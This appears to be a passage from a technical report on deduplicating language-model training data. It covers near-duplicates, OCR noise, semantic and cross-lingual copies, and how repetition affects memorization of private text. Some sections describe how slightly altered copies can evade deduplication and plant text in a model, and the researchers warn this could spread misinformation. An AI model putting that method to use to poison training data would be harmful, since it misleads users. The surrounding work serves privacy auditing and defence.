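Many developers delete repeated runs of at least 50 tokens. In SlimPajama, this rule would leave an average of about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of each passage, and 6,000 within 30. At these distances, each altered copy adds more than 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy (ρ > 0.3), so the 6,000 altered copies would add at least as much as 1,800 exact ones.

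These figures are estimates, because Shilov and colleagues did not deduplicate the whole data set again. They counted an altered copy as removed if it shared a 50-token run with the original passage. A real deduplication program would also remove text that two altered copies share with each other, so fewer copies would survive. But a program that cuts out only the matching run leaves the rest of the passage, which can still contribute to memorization.

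A passage needs only a few changes to survive deduplication. In a 2024 study, Shilov and colleagues designed copyright traps, artificial passages that authors hide in their work so that they can later test whether a model was trained on it. Authors need to repeat a trap many times, but deduplication would remove exact copies, so the researchers made ten versions of each 100-token trap by replacing tokens at roughly even intervals. They then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included these versions.

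| Versions in the training data | AUC | Longest run shared by any two versions, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exact copies | 0.90 | 100 |
| 10 versions, 4 tokens replaced | 0.86 | 41 |
| 10 versions, 8 tokens replaced | 0.83 | 22 |
| 10 versions, 16 tokens replaced | 0.75 | 11 |
| 1 copy | 0.59 | none |

Four changes per version are usually enough to get past a deduplication rule that looks for matching 50-token sequences, and 16 are enough for a 20-token rule. In both cases the model memorizes the trap much better than it would after seeing it once. The researchers warn that someone could use the same technique to make models memorize misinformation.

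A 20-token rule would catch more of the closest copies in SlimPajama, but it would still leave thousands of copies within 20 to 50 edits of each passage, where ρ is at least 0.2. The study did not measure how much useful text such a rule would delete. Lee and colleagues found no accidental matches at 25 tokens, so most 20-token matches are probably real copies. But these include quotations, book titles, addresses and standard legal wording, and pages often don't make sense without them. Deleting them would break many more sentences than a 50-token rule does.

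Even this stricter rule would miss the reworded version of Marta's notice, in which she "manages the old boat shed". That version shares no run of more than five words with the original, but it still contains the whole telephone number.

Comparing every passage by edit distance would find far more of these copies, but it is too slow for a whole training set. The edit-distance check in *Beam Model Technical Report* compares only whole documents, so it would miss a paragraph that appears in slightly different forms on two otherwise different pages. An auditor can still search for a limited list of sensitive or heavily repeated passages. The SlimPajama search covered 300 passages, including some with about 100 or 10,000 exact copies, and searching 5% of the data took 96 hours on 80 processors. To save time, the program calculated the edit distance only when a window of text shared at least 50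 tokens with one of the passages.

### How far the results apply

The values of ρ come from small models. They were similar for GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, and slightly higher for one with 125 million. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict ρ for a model a hundred times larger.

The researchers also continued training finished models instead of training new ones. The run took only about 2,100 steps, so the copies of each canary were never far apart. In full training, copies can be hundreds of thousands of steps apart, so the model has much more time to forget them. The model also forgets exact copies, so ρ might stay the same, but the study does not show that it would.

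Another limitation is that ρ measures the effect on membership tests, and altered copies may do less to help a model reproduce text. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each canary and compared its continuation with the original using BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Copies in the training data | Average BLEU, 1.3B model | Average BLEU, 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|
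| 1 exact copy | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 exact copy and 9 with 50 tokens replaced | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1 exact copy and 9 with 10 tokens replaced | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 10 exact copies | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Lightly altered copies clearly made the text easier to extract. Copies with half their tokens replaced made little or no difference to extraction, even though they raised the membership AUC for the smaller model from 0.61 to 0.75. A ρ of 0.19 is therefore a sign that a membership test may succeed, but weak evidence that anyone could extract the passage. Extraction was difficult even with ten exact copies, when the models completed only four or five of the 100 canaries exactly.

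The researchers counted altered copies in SlimPajama for passages chosen for being heavily repeated, and they do not expect a random passage to have many altered copies. Still, SlimPajama has more than 700,000 passages with at least 1,000 exact copies each, although one long licence may account for many overlapping passages. Much of this text is probably harmless boilerplate. The search does not show how many altered copies a typical private document has.

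In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model on the rest. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the removed passages. The researchers chose a few of these at random and found near-duplicates of every one in the data.

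Deleting any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage reduced the share to about 1%. The remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* reports a higher figure of 74.4% for the same kind of test, in a model with about 1.5 billion weights trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Both experiments show that deleting exact copies often fails to stop a fully trained model from reproducing a passage. However, neither gives a value for ρ, and some of the completed passages may have been easy to predict.

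Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can memorize a text from altered copies alone. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article, and made 2,000 altered versions of each. After brief further training on versions with about half the tokens replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion weights completed the original text word for word. Larger models, up to 9 billion weights, generally did better. Versions that each contained only a 25-token piece of the text, surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked, but a program that first converts everything to lower case would recognize those versions as exact copies. Real websites rarely produce thousands of altered versions of a text, so these results matter mainly for deliberate attempts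 to evade deduplication.

### Why removing one copy at a time misleads

One way to find out whether a model has memorized a text is to train it with and without that text and compare the results. The difference is the text's counterfactual influence on itself, or self-influence:

self-influence = average loss without the text − average loss with the text

A large value means that the model predicts the text much better after training on it. However, the method can give a low value to text that the model has memorized from altered copies.

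Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, studied near-duplicates by training GPT-Neo 1.3B on questions and answers. They used 1,000 ordinary records and 100 records that each came in five versions, the original and four with one token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data, then trained a model on all of it and measured how closely its answers matched the originals.

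| Type of record | Self-influence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No near-duplicates | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| Four near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence but were five times as easy to extract by this measure. When the researchers left out one of these records, the model still trained on an average of two near-duplicates, so its predictions changed little. One answer explained how a fish wholesaler had invented the name "Chilean sea bass". The model reproduced most of it word for word, but got the wholesaler's name wrong and changed the date.

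The records with near-duplicates were easier to extract, as expected, since the model trained on five versions of each instead of one. Self-influence wrongly indicated the opposite, and the same problem could affect other measures that researchers check against it. Tiwari and colleagues tested their measure of memorization by removing one prefix and its continuation at a time and retraining the model. If a passage had altered copies elsewhere in the data, this test could make it look like common text that the model had not memorized.

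Meeus and colleagues suggest examining how every training record affects the target. For records without near-duplicates, the most influential record had about nine times the influence of the next one. For those with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3. A low ratio also helped them find near-duplicate pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image data set. Training 1,000 large language models is infeasible, but a developer who retrains a smaller one to test a text's effect can avoid the error by removing the text and all its altered copies together. Retraining without Marta's original notice but with the reworded one could make it look as if the model had never memorized her number.

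## The same text in another format, language or wording

A web page, a PDF and a scan of the same article can look alike to a reader but produce three different strings of characters. A translation shares almost no wording with the original. Deduplication programs that compare characters or words often keep such copies. Researchers know less about how much these copies add to memorization than about the effect of passages with a few changed words.

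### One notice in five formats

Suppose the newsletter carrying Marta's notice exists in five formats. The table shows how the notice might look after a program extracts the text from each.

| Format | Extracted text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Marta Lindqvist runs the boat shed at Orrin Point; after six, call her on 555 0142. | Nothing in the notice, though menus and links may surround it |
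| PDF | Marta Lindqvist runs the boat shed at Orrin Point; af- ter six, call her ORRIN GAZETTE 7 on 555 0142. | A line-end hyphen splits a word, and a page header and page number interrupt the sentence |
| Scan | Marta Lindqvist runs tbe boat shed at 0rrin Point; after s1x, call her on 555 O142. | The recognition software misreads characters |
| E-book | Marta Lindqvist runs the boat shed at Orrin Point;3 after six, call her on 555 0142. | A footnote number appears, and each article sits in a separate file |
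| Transcript of a recording | marta lindquist runs the boat shed at orrin point after six call her on five five five oh one four two | Capitals and punctuation disappear, the surname changes and the digits become words |

Text is hard to extract from PDFs because they store a page's appearance. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a training set made from web PDFs, explains that a PDF is a series of commands that place characters at positions on the page. The extraction program has to work out the order of the columns and where each paragraph ends. It may put a footnote in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page, while the e-book version has all the notes at the end.

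Two copies of a text can look the same on screen but have different hashes, because a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and "fi" as two letters or as a single joined character, called a ligature.

Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, give an idea of how common such changes are. They removed 2.3 billion line-end hyphens, 434 million page numbers and 273 million running headers and footers from 983,003 scanned volumes in Harvard Library's collection. The removed hyphens averaged 4.9 per page in English books and 11.3 in Latin ones. On a page of 350 words, these hyphens alone would alter about 1.4% of the words in English and 3.2% in Latin.

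Splitting a text can hide a copy even if every character is unchanged. If a website publishes a book as ten separate chapters of equal length, the Jaccard similarity between each chapter and the whole book is only about 0.1.

### How many wrong words hide a copy

Take a clean web page and a scan of the same long article, and let e be the share of words that the scan gets wrong. A five-word sequence stays intact only if all five words are right, which has probability u = (1 − e)⁵. If each copy has n sequences, they share un of them, and 2n − un occur in at least one copy. The Jaccard similarity is therefore:

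J = u / (2 − u)

The MinHash formula then gives the chance that the program flags the pair. For a program that removes matching runs of 50 words or more, the share of the text it can catch is:

share caught = (1 − e)⁵⁰ × (1 + 49e)

The table gives the results for Lee and colleagues' MinHash settings and for the settings in *FinePDFs*, both applied to five-word sequences.

| Words with errors | Jaccard similarity | Flagged, 450 bands of 20 | Flagged, 32 bands of 10 | Text in matching runs of 50 words |
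|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 2% | 0.82 | over 99.9% | 99% | 72% |
| 3% | 0.75 | 78% | 85% | 54% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 4% | 28% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.42 | about 0% | 0.5% | 3% |

With the first settings, the program almost always finds the copy at 2% errors and almost always misses it at 5%. Detection drops this quickly because a small character error rate produces a much larger word error rate. If 99% of a scan's characters are correct and its errors are independent, about 5% of its five-letter words contain a mistake. Removing exact runs becomes less effective more gradually. At 5% errors, it still removes about a quarter of the copy but leaves the rest.

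These results assume that errors affect words independently, that only one copy has errors, and that no five-word sequence occurs twice in the article or arises by accident from an error. They also leave out hyphens, headers and missing text. Real recognition errors often cluster around stains, tables and bad print, which leaves more sequences intact than independent errors would. However, two scans of the same article each have their own errors. If 2% of the words in each scan are wrong, the similarity is 0.69 and the first settings flag the pair only 24% of the time.

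Lee and colleagues' second check can also reject a correct match, because a scan falls below the minimum similarity of 0.8 once about 2.3% of its words are wrong. *Olmo 3* describes skipping this check for its collection of academic PDFs and aiming for pairs that are at least 75% similar, which allows for more wrong words.

### A test on old newspapers

Real copies can be much harder to match than the example implies. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) studied American newspapers from 1920 to 1977, which often printed the same news agency stories. Copies of each story appeared within a few days, so trained annotators could find them all by reading every front-page article from a short period. They labelled articles from 973 newspapers and counted two as duplicates if they came from the same source article, however much editors had cut them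 or text-recognition software had garbled them.

The duplicate pairs in the test set had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, measured on five-word sequences, and 19 per cent shared no run of ten words. Both recognition errors and heavy cutting by editors reduced the overlap.

The researchers compared four methods. Two count shared word sequences, either directly or through hashing. The other two use neural networks. One of these turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The researchers trained it on pairs of noisy copies and pairs of different articles. The scores below measure how well each method's groups match the annotators' groups, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

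| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hashing (MinHash) | 73.7 |
| Direct comparison of word sequences | 75.0 |
| Embeddings trained on noisy copies | 91.5 |
| The same embeddings, with a second network checking the closest pairs | 93.7 |
| Ordinary embeddings, without training on noisy copies | 70 |

Ordinary embeddings did slightly worse than hashing at finding copies. They measure whether two texts have similar meanings, and two reporters' accounts of the same event can be similar in meaning without one being a copy of the other. Embeddings trained on examples of real copies did better.

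The trained embeddings took 11 hours and 45 minutes to process 10 million articles on one graphics processor, while hashing took 3 hours and 40 minutes. The embeddings are therefore practical for a collection of that size, though a web crawl can be a thousand times larger.

Silcock and colleagues also ran both methods on about 13 million news articles in C4. The embedding method put 902,019 articles into duplicate groups, while hashing put 81,994 into groups. The hashing run compared ten-word sequences and required a similarity of 0.8. A copy falls below that threshold once just over 1% of its words are wrong. Looser settings would have found more duplicates, so the elevenfold gap exaggerates the weakness of hashing. The researchers also checked a sample of the groups that only one method found. About 20% of the embedding groups were wrong, compared with 44% of the hashing groups.

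### PDFs alongside web pages

Developers of recent PDF collections remove many copies, but mostly by comparing PDFs with other PDFs. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a data set built from 84.9 million PDF captures from German academic websites. The captures contained only 15.0 million different files. After extraction and filtering, 13.0 million texts remained, and 2.4 million of them were identical to another text even though the files differed. Comparing exact texts finds these copies but misses any pair that differs by a single text-recognition error.

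In *FinePDFs*, exact matching reduced the English part from 582.7 million documents to 363.7 million. A spam filter left 313.4 million, and MinHash then removed about a third of those, leaving 206.9 million. The MinHash step in *Olmo 3* removed only 2.3% of 160 million PDFs. The two collections came from different crawls, so the difference in removal rates is weak evidence of which program works better. A large set of horse-racing records remained in *FinePDFs* after deduplication, probably because the names change from one race to the next.

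*FinePDFs* compares the quality of PDFs and web text by training small models on each and on mixtures of the two. Adding PDFs to web data improved test scores. *FinePDFs* does not describe a search for documents that appear in both collections. If an agency publishes a report as a web page and a PDF, a developer who mixes the collections may therefore train on both versions. An auditor should ask whether deduplication ran on the final mixture or only within each source.

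None of these studies trained a model on one work in several formats and then measured how much of it the model could reproduce. The closest evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues' experiments, in which a copy with 5 of every 100 tokens replaced added about 0.78 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. A scan with 5% of its words wrong probably adds less, because a misread word often becomes several unusual tokens. Even if such a scan adds only half as much as an exact copy, that is enough to matter, and MinHash would usually miss it. Transcripts and badly scrambled PDFs may behave differently and would need separate tests.

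### Matching by meaning

Semantic deduplication tries to remove texts that say the same thing, whatever their wording. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes the best-known method, SemDeDup, which works like this:

1. Turn each document into an embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters, so that the program only has to compare documents within a cluster.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair in a cluster. It is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
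4. If a pair's similarity is above a chosen threshold, treat the documents as duplicates and remove one.

The right threshold depends on the embedding model and on what the developer wants to find. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for selecting web data, gives 0.95 as a typical choice. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of reworded test questions in training data, reports a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6 for its own search. Fewer than 1% of its candidate pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates.

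Some developers choose a deduplication threshold that leaves them with the amount of data they want. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) describes setting SemDeDup's threshold by hand in this way, which kept 63% of one image collection and 80% of another. This is reasonable for saving computing time, but removal at such a threshold does not show that the items were copies.

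Comparing documents by meaning can lead to wrongful removals. A notice for a different boat shed, with another owner and telephone number, has nearly the same meaning as Marta's, so a program could delete it as a duplicate even though it contains different facts. In the newspaper articles that Silcock and colleagues studied, the typical false matches were an updated version of a story, a different report on the same event, or an article with the same quotation. Deleting an updated story could remove the only correct version of a fact.

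*CuraWeb* proposes a softer rule for pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.00. Each close match adds to a document's penalty score, so a document is not deleted immediately after one match. The developers say this saves many useful technical documents, but it may also keep a text with only one close copy, which is a drawback if the aim is to reduce memorization.

Semantic deduplication also misses some copies. SemDeDup never compares two documents in different clusters. Silcock and colleagues' model used only the first 512 tokens of each article, so it would miss Marta's notice on the last page of a newsletter. Even when the model's input includes the notice, one sentence hardly affects the embedding of a long document.

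### Translations and more capable models

Whether a translation counts as a duplicate may depend on the model being trained. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing gradients. A document's gradient shows how to change the model's weights to reduce its loss on that document fastest. If two documents have similar gradients, training on one also helps the model predict the other.

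The researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each. They translated the pages into Chinese, French and German, dropped 5% of the words, replaced 5% of the characters, or capitalized every other letter. They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of each original and those of its altered versions, with pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

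In weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no more similar to the original than an unrelated English page. Similarity depended more on language and capitalization than on content. In more capable models, the altered versions were clearly closer to the original than unrelated pages were. The same shift occurred during the training of a single model, and it took fewer steps in larger models.

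Kazdan and colleagues use a simple formula to show the consequence. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K different meanings, and let a be the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. The amount of independent training data is then roughly:

effective number of documents = n / (1 + a × (n − 1) / K)

In an invented example, a data set has a million documents with 100,000 distinct meanings. If a is 0.1, the documents are equivalent to about 500,000 independent ones, and if a is 0.5, to about 167,000. The same data set therefore contains less new material for the more capable model, which has the higher a. The formula assumes that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients.

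The researchers also calculated embeddings for about 190 million pages of FineWeb-Edu, which its developers had already deduplicated. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour. In a larger sample, the nearest neighbour is closer even by chance. Up to about a million pages, the distance shrank along a predictable curve, but above 10 million it shrank much faster. In a collection of machine-written text, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

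Two different lessons on photosynthesis may have similar embeddings, so a close neighbour in this test is not necessarily a copy or translation. But the result means that a semantic deduplication threshold that removes 5% of a small sample will remove a larger share of the full collection, so developers should check its effect at full size.

The researchers also trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on limited pools of documents. Repetition hurt the larger models more than expected from the smaller models' results. The pools contained exact repeats, which the researchers call a worst-case substitute, because they could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates. The experiment measured loss and did not test whether any model could reproduce a document.

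### Why similar gradients do not mean verbatim recall

Despite the apparent contradiction, these results can be consistent with Shilov and colleagues' finding that memorization depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning, because they are based on different measurements.

Training on a translation lowers the average loss on the original because their gradients are aligned, but a model needs far more than that to reproduce a passage word for word. Raising each token's probability from 0.3 to 0.33 makes a 50-token passage more than 100 times as likely, but the model still has only about 1 chance in 10²⁴ of producing it.

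A translation also reinforces some parts of a text more than others. A German version of Marta's notice links her name to the same seven digits, but it does little to make the model more likely to produce "runs the boat shed" than "manages the boathouse". *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) offers a possible mechanism. In its tests on ten languages, models represented a fact's subject and the relation in question in a form shared across languages, but the final step, retrieving the answer, depended on the language.

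Model size is another difference. Shilov and colleagues tested only small models, and Kazdan and colleagues found that alignment grows with capability. Translations and paraphrases may therefore add more to verbatim memorization in today's largest models than in small ones. Neither study tested this directly by training a large model on translations of a text and checking whether it could reproduce the original wording.

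### What crosses from one language to another

Models can recognize a book from a translation that was almost certainly not in their training data. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of the books. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o named the book and its author, and how often it filled in a hidden character name.

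| Version of the passage | Named the book and author | Filled in the hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translation | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New translation | 69.4% | 6.3% |

Translation reduces recognition much less than it reduces recall of a specific word. Much of that recognition depends on names. Across all the models tested, hiding the character's name reduced recognition of the new translations from 36.5% to 6.7%. For books published in 2024, which the models had probably not trained on, accuracy was close to zero.

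Srivastava and colleagues also played passages to models that accept audio. One version of GPT-4o identified up to 75.5% of the spoken English passages. This shows that a model can recognize a text in a format it did not train on, but not what happens when the training data contains both the book and a recording.

Models can reproduce memorized personal data across languages more easily than memorized prose. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) found that models also output some personal details memorized from English web pages when the prompt was a translation. This happened more often with multilingual models than with models trained mainly on English. A search for a sample of the translations found no copies online, so the models had probably not been trained on them.

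Paraphrasing the prompt sharply reduced the success rate, even in English. A faithful translation keeps the names and details in the same order, while the paraphrases deliberately changed both the order and the wording. An email address is also the same in every language, so the model only has to connect the prompt to the address. This fits both earlier findings, since the models can link a translated prompt to the original but still depend heavily on its details. A developer who tests for leaks only in English may therefore underestimate them.

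The evidence on training with several languages is weaker. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization in 95 languages and found that, among similar languages, those with less training text tended to have higher memorization. The researchers suggest that memorization in one language is connected to memorization in related languages. But they sampled passages at random without matching them by number of copies, so the pattern could also arise because web pages in the languages with less training text contain more repetition.

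*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, shows how copies of a text in other languages can enter training data. Its developers gave the model the first half of 965 training documents and flagged 51 for possible memorization. Of these, 23 were parallel texts, which contain the same content in two or more languages. This repetition can make the second half easy to predict, so a flag does not prove memorization. But one flagged Estonian medical text had appeared three times in the Estonian data, twice in the parallel data, and again in translation elsewhere. Deduplicating each part separately would have left several versions of it.

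### What to do, in order

The easiest remedy is to extract the text cleanly, which avoids errors that would otherwise require special matching. Developers should first remove identical files, which saved the *RefinedGAW* team 69.8 million extractions. If a PDF contains usable text, they should extract it directly and use recognition software only for scans. The recognition software used for *FinePDFs* sometimes generated fluent, made-up paragraphs for blank pages or pages of pictures. This affected about 0.1% of pages, and the developers used a second model to find and remove the made-up text.

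Cleaning also means removing headers, page numbers and line-end hyphens. Lowry-Duda and colleagues treated a line near the top or bottom of a page as a header if at least three near-identical lines occurred within five pages. For each line-end hyphen, they used a small language model to choose whether to join the two parts, keep the hyphen, or keep the hyphen and add a space. It joined them about 89% of the time. Simple rules can also remove real content. For example, nearly every line in a book of multiplication tables looked like a page number.

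The next step is to normalise the text for comparison. The Harvard project replaces ligatures with ordinary letters and standardises quotation marks and spaces, for matching only. For transcripts, a developer could also convert spoken numbers to digits. But normalisation cannot repair badly misread words. When Silcock and colleagues replaced every word with its nearest dictionary match, comparing embeddings still worked much better than comparing word sequences.

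Developers should compare units smaller than whole books. The Harvard collection contains three separate volumes of John Galsworthy's play *The Pigeon* and an anthology that includes it with two other plays. Comparing whole books could miss the anthology, but comparing paragraphs finds the shared text. Across the collection, 96% of the duplicate groups spanned more than one volume. Text-recognition errors can still split copies of the same passage into separate groups. The two largest groups, with 21,056 and 19,072 copies, were versions of the same library notice about fines.

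Shorter word sequences help as well. In the earlier example with 5% errors, changing from five-word to three-word sequences raises the similarity from 0.63 to 0.75 and the chance that MinHash flags the pair from 4% to 76%. The developer also has to lower the threshold in any later check and accept more accidental matches.

Developers can use titles and identifiers to find copies even when the extracted text is unusable. *Africa-Papers* (2026) describes a collection of academic papers, many of which exist as a preprint, a journal article and a copy in a university archive. Its program discarded 145,421 duplicates by comparing DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), simplified titles, archive identifiers and file hashes. This method misses a play inside an anthology and any page that quotes a paper without naming it. It can also delete a version with different content, so developers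 should compare the texts where possible. Matching a translation to its original usually requires a catalogue that links the two.

Embeddings come last because they take more compute and their mistakes are harder to predict. They work best for suggesting pairs that another test then confirms. *SieveIVF* (2026) describes a Tencent system that uses embeddings to find candidates and can then rule some out using other information, such as text recognised in an image. For translations, a developer could require both versions to contain the same names, dates and numbers. Embedding paragraphs instead of whole documents also helps, as does training the embedding model on real noisy copies. Before deleting anything, the developer should read a sample of pairs just above the similarity threshold, where updated stories and other people's notices are most likely to appear.

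## Deciding how far to deduplicate

A stricter deduplication rule removes more repetition but also deletes more useful text. A lower similarity threshold merges pages that differ in substance, and a shorter minimum match breaks more sentences. Comparing a whole collection at once also takes more computation than comparing it in parts. The right setting depends on what the developer wants to prevent, because a text can become easy to extract with far less repetition than it takes to make the model noticeably worse.

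### What repetition does to model quality

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. Of these tokens, 90% came from text used only once and 10% from a small repeated subset. When the subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million weights performed about as well as a model half its size.

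Repeating data a moderate number of times did the most damage. Repeating a large subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset a huge number of times. The researchers suspect that in between, the model can memorize the subset but uses up much of its capacity doing so. The repetition most harmed the models' ability to copy from the prompt. When 3% of training tokens were repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, models handled a paragraph that recurred in the prompt about as well as models a third their size, while their loss on ordinary text matched that of models at most 15% smaller.

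Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, updated the experiment by training larger models for longer, again with 10% repeated tokens. At the most harmful number of repeats, a model with 344 million weights did only as well as it would have without repetition on 67% of the computation. That number was about 155 for this model and about 1,400 for one with 34 million weights. Larger models may therefore be harmed by fewer repeats, but the researchers warn that their formula cannot give exact predictions for very large models.

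Ordinary web duplication usually does less damage than the duplication in these experiments. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as those trained on the original, and in some cases had up to 10% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. But a very strict rule can remove most of a data set without improving the model. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) dropped every document in a sample of C4 that shared 100 characters with another. This cut the sample from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion, which they repeated four times to fill the training run. Average scores on 19 language tasks did not improve, though the researchers note that the rule may have reduced memorization, which they did not test.

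### How often developers can reuse data

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly repeated data loses its value. A model with 8.7 billion weights that went through 44 billion tokens four times had only 0.5% higher loss than one trained once on 178 billion. They estimate the value of repeated data as:

equivalent fresh tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

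U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. Training for four epochs is worth about as much as training for one epoch on 3.7U unique tokens, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5U. No number of epochs is worth more than 16U.

This formula never predicts that another epoch will make the model worse, although in practice it can. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting, which means fitting the training text at the expense of new text. In its simplest form, with N for the number of weights and P for a constant estimated from the training runs, it is:

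extra loss = P × R × N / U

The penalty for repeating data grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the older formula gives an optimum of 950 million weights and seven epochs, while the new one gives 2.2 billion weights and three epochs. The researchers trained both models, and the larger one had lower perplexity (17.73 against 19.34). Choosing the larger model could raise or lower memorization, because it sees each document fewer times but larger models memorize more from each exposure. The formula was fitted to runs with up to 1 billion weights and 16 epochs, so it may not hold for today's largest models.

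Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small, reduced P by about 70%, but it made single-epoch training slightly worse. The study did not test whether weight decay reduces extraction.

The best number of repeats also depends on the text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text used once, mixed with one specialised collection used one to seven times. Loss on new text of the same kind as the collection was lowest with five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Larger models tolerated slightly more passes if the training run grew in proportion to the model, but fewer if the run's length stayed fixed.

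A developer short of good text can also accept slightly lower-quality documents. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), this consistently worked better than repeating a narrow set of the best ones. It also reduces how many times the model sees each document.

These limits don't show how much repetition is safe for privacy. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could train on small specialised data sets up to 64 times before overfitting. For the 8B Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple membership test was almost perfect for book passages with 64 copies in its training data. The models and training methods differ, but a developer who repeats private data until quality starts to fall may have repeated it far too often to protect privacy.

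### Within each crawl or across all of them

The FineWeb developers compared two ways of running MinHash on 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens, while removing them across all snapshots left 4 trillion. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 350 billion tokens sampled from each version. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that models trained on the data deduplicated across all snapshots performed little better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated. Models trained on the data deduplicated within each snapshot performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb, the strong public data set introduced in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*.

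To find out why, the developers examined a snapshot from 2013. The global run had started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so it deleted pages from the 2013 snapshot that matched pages in later ones. It kept 31 billion tokens, about 10% of the snapshot. The developers then took the deleted text and removed only the copies within that snapshot, which left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on this text did better than one trained on the text the global run had kept. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

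*FineWeb* suggests that most of the benefit of deduplication probably comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that further removal from clusters smaller than about 100, roughly the number of crawls, may do harm. *FineWeb2* attributes this harm to junk pages that occur only once. Deduplication keeps all of them, so they make up a larger share of the remaining data.

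This is weaker evidence against global deduplication than it may seem. Good pages deleted from the 2013 snapshot still had a copy in a later one, so the collection lost few of them entirely. Deduplication mainly changed the balance between good and bad pages, which a better quality filter could correct. When the FineWeb2 developers deduplicated globally within each language, models trained on the deduplicated data generally did better than models trained on the original data, though the gain varied widely among the nine languages tested.

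The FineWeb trial was also too small to show the full effect of the remaining copies. If a document occurs 100 times in 20 trillion tokens, a sample of 350 billion contains it fewer than two times on average. The developers illustrated this problem with a simulation. In a full training run, a page that stayed online through all 96 crawls could appear 96 times in one epoch. That may be acceptable for an encyclopedia article, but it is a serious risk for a page with someone's home address. Copies across crawls are common. For *Olmo 3*, exact matching across crawls removed 43% of the documents left after matching within each crawl.

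### How repetition returns after deduplication

The number of copies in a data set is only the starting point for counting how often a model trains on a text:

exposures = copies left × repeats of their source × epochs

Suppose three copies of Marta's notice remain after deduplication, all in a collection of local news. The developer includes that collection twice because it is well written, and trains for four epochs. The model trains on the notice 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 times, although a developer who trusted the deduplication might assume it did so only once. If the copies are in sources with different repeat counts, the developer should calculate the count for each source and add the results.

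Altered copies add somewhat less than exact ones. If two of the three copies have a ρ of 0.65, the three count as about 2.3 exact copies, or 18 exposures after upsampling and four epochs. This estimate is rough because nobody has tested whether ρ stays the same over several epochs, and Kandpal and colleagues found that extra epochs raise regeneration less than extra copies do. It is still much closer to the truth than counting the document once.

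Many developers repeat good sources on purpose. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes dividing web data into twenty quality tiers and setting a repeat rate for each. A quality classifier may rate a well-written page of personal details highly, so developers should check for such pages before raising a tier's repeat rate.

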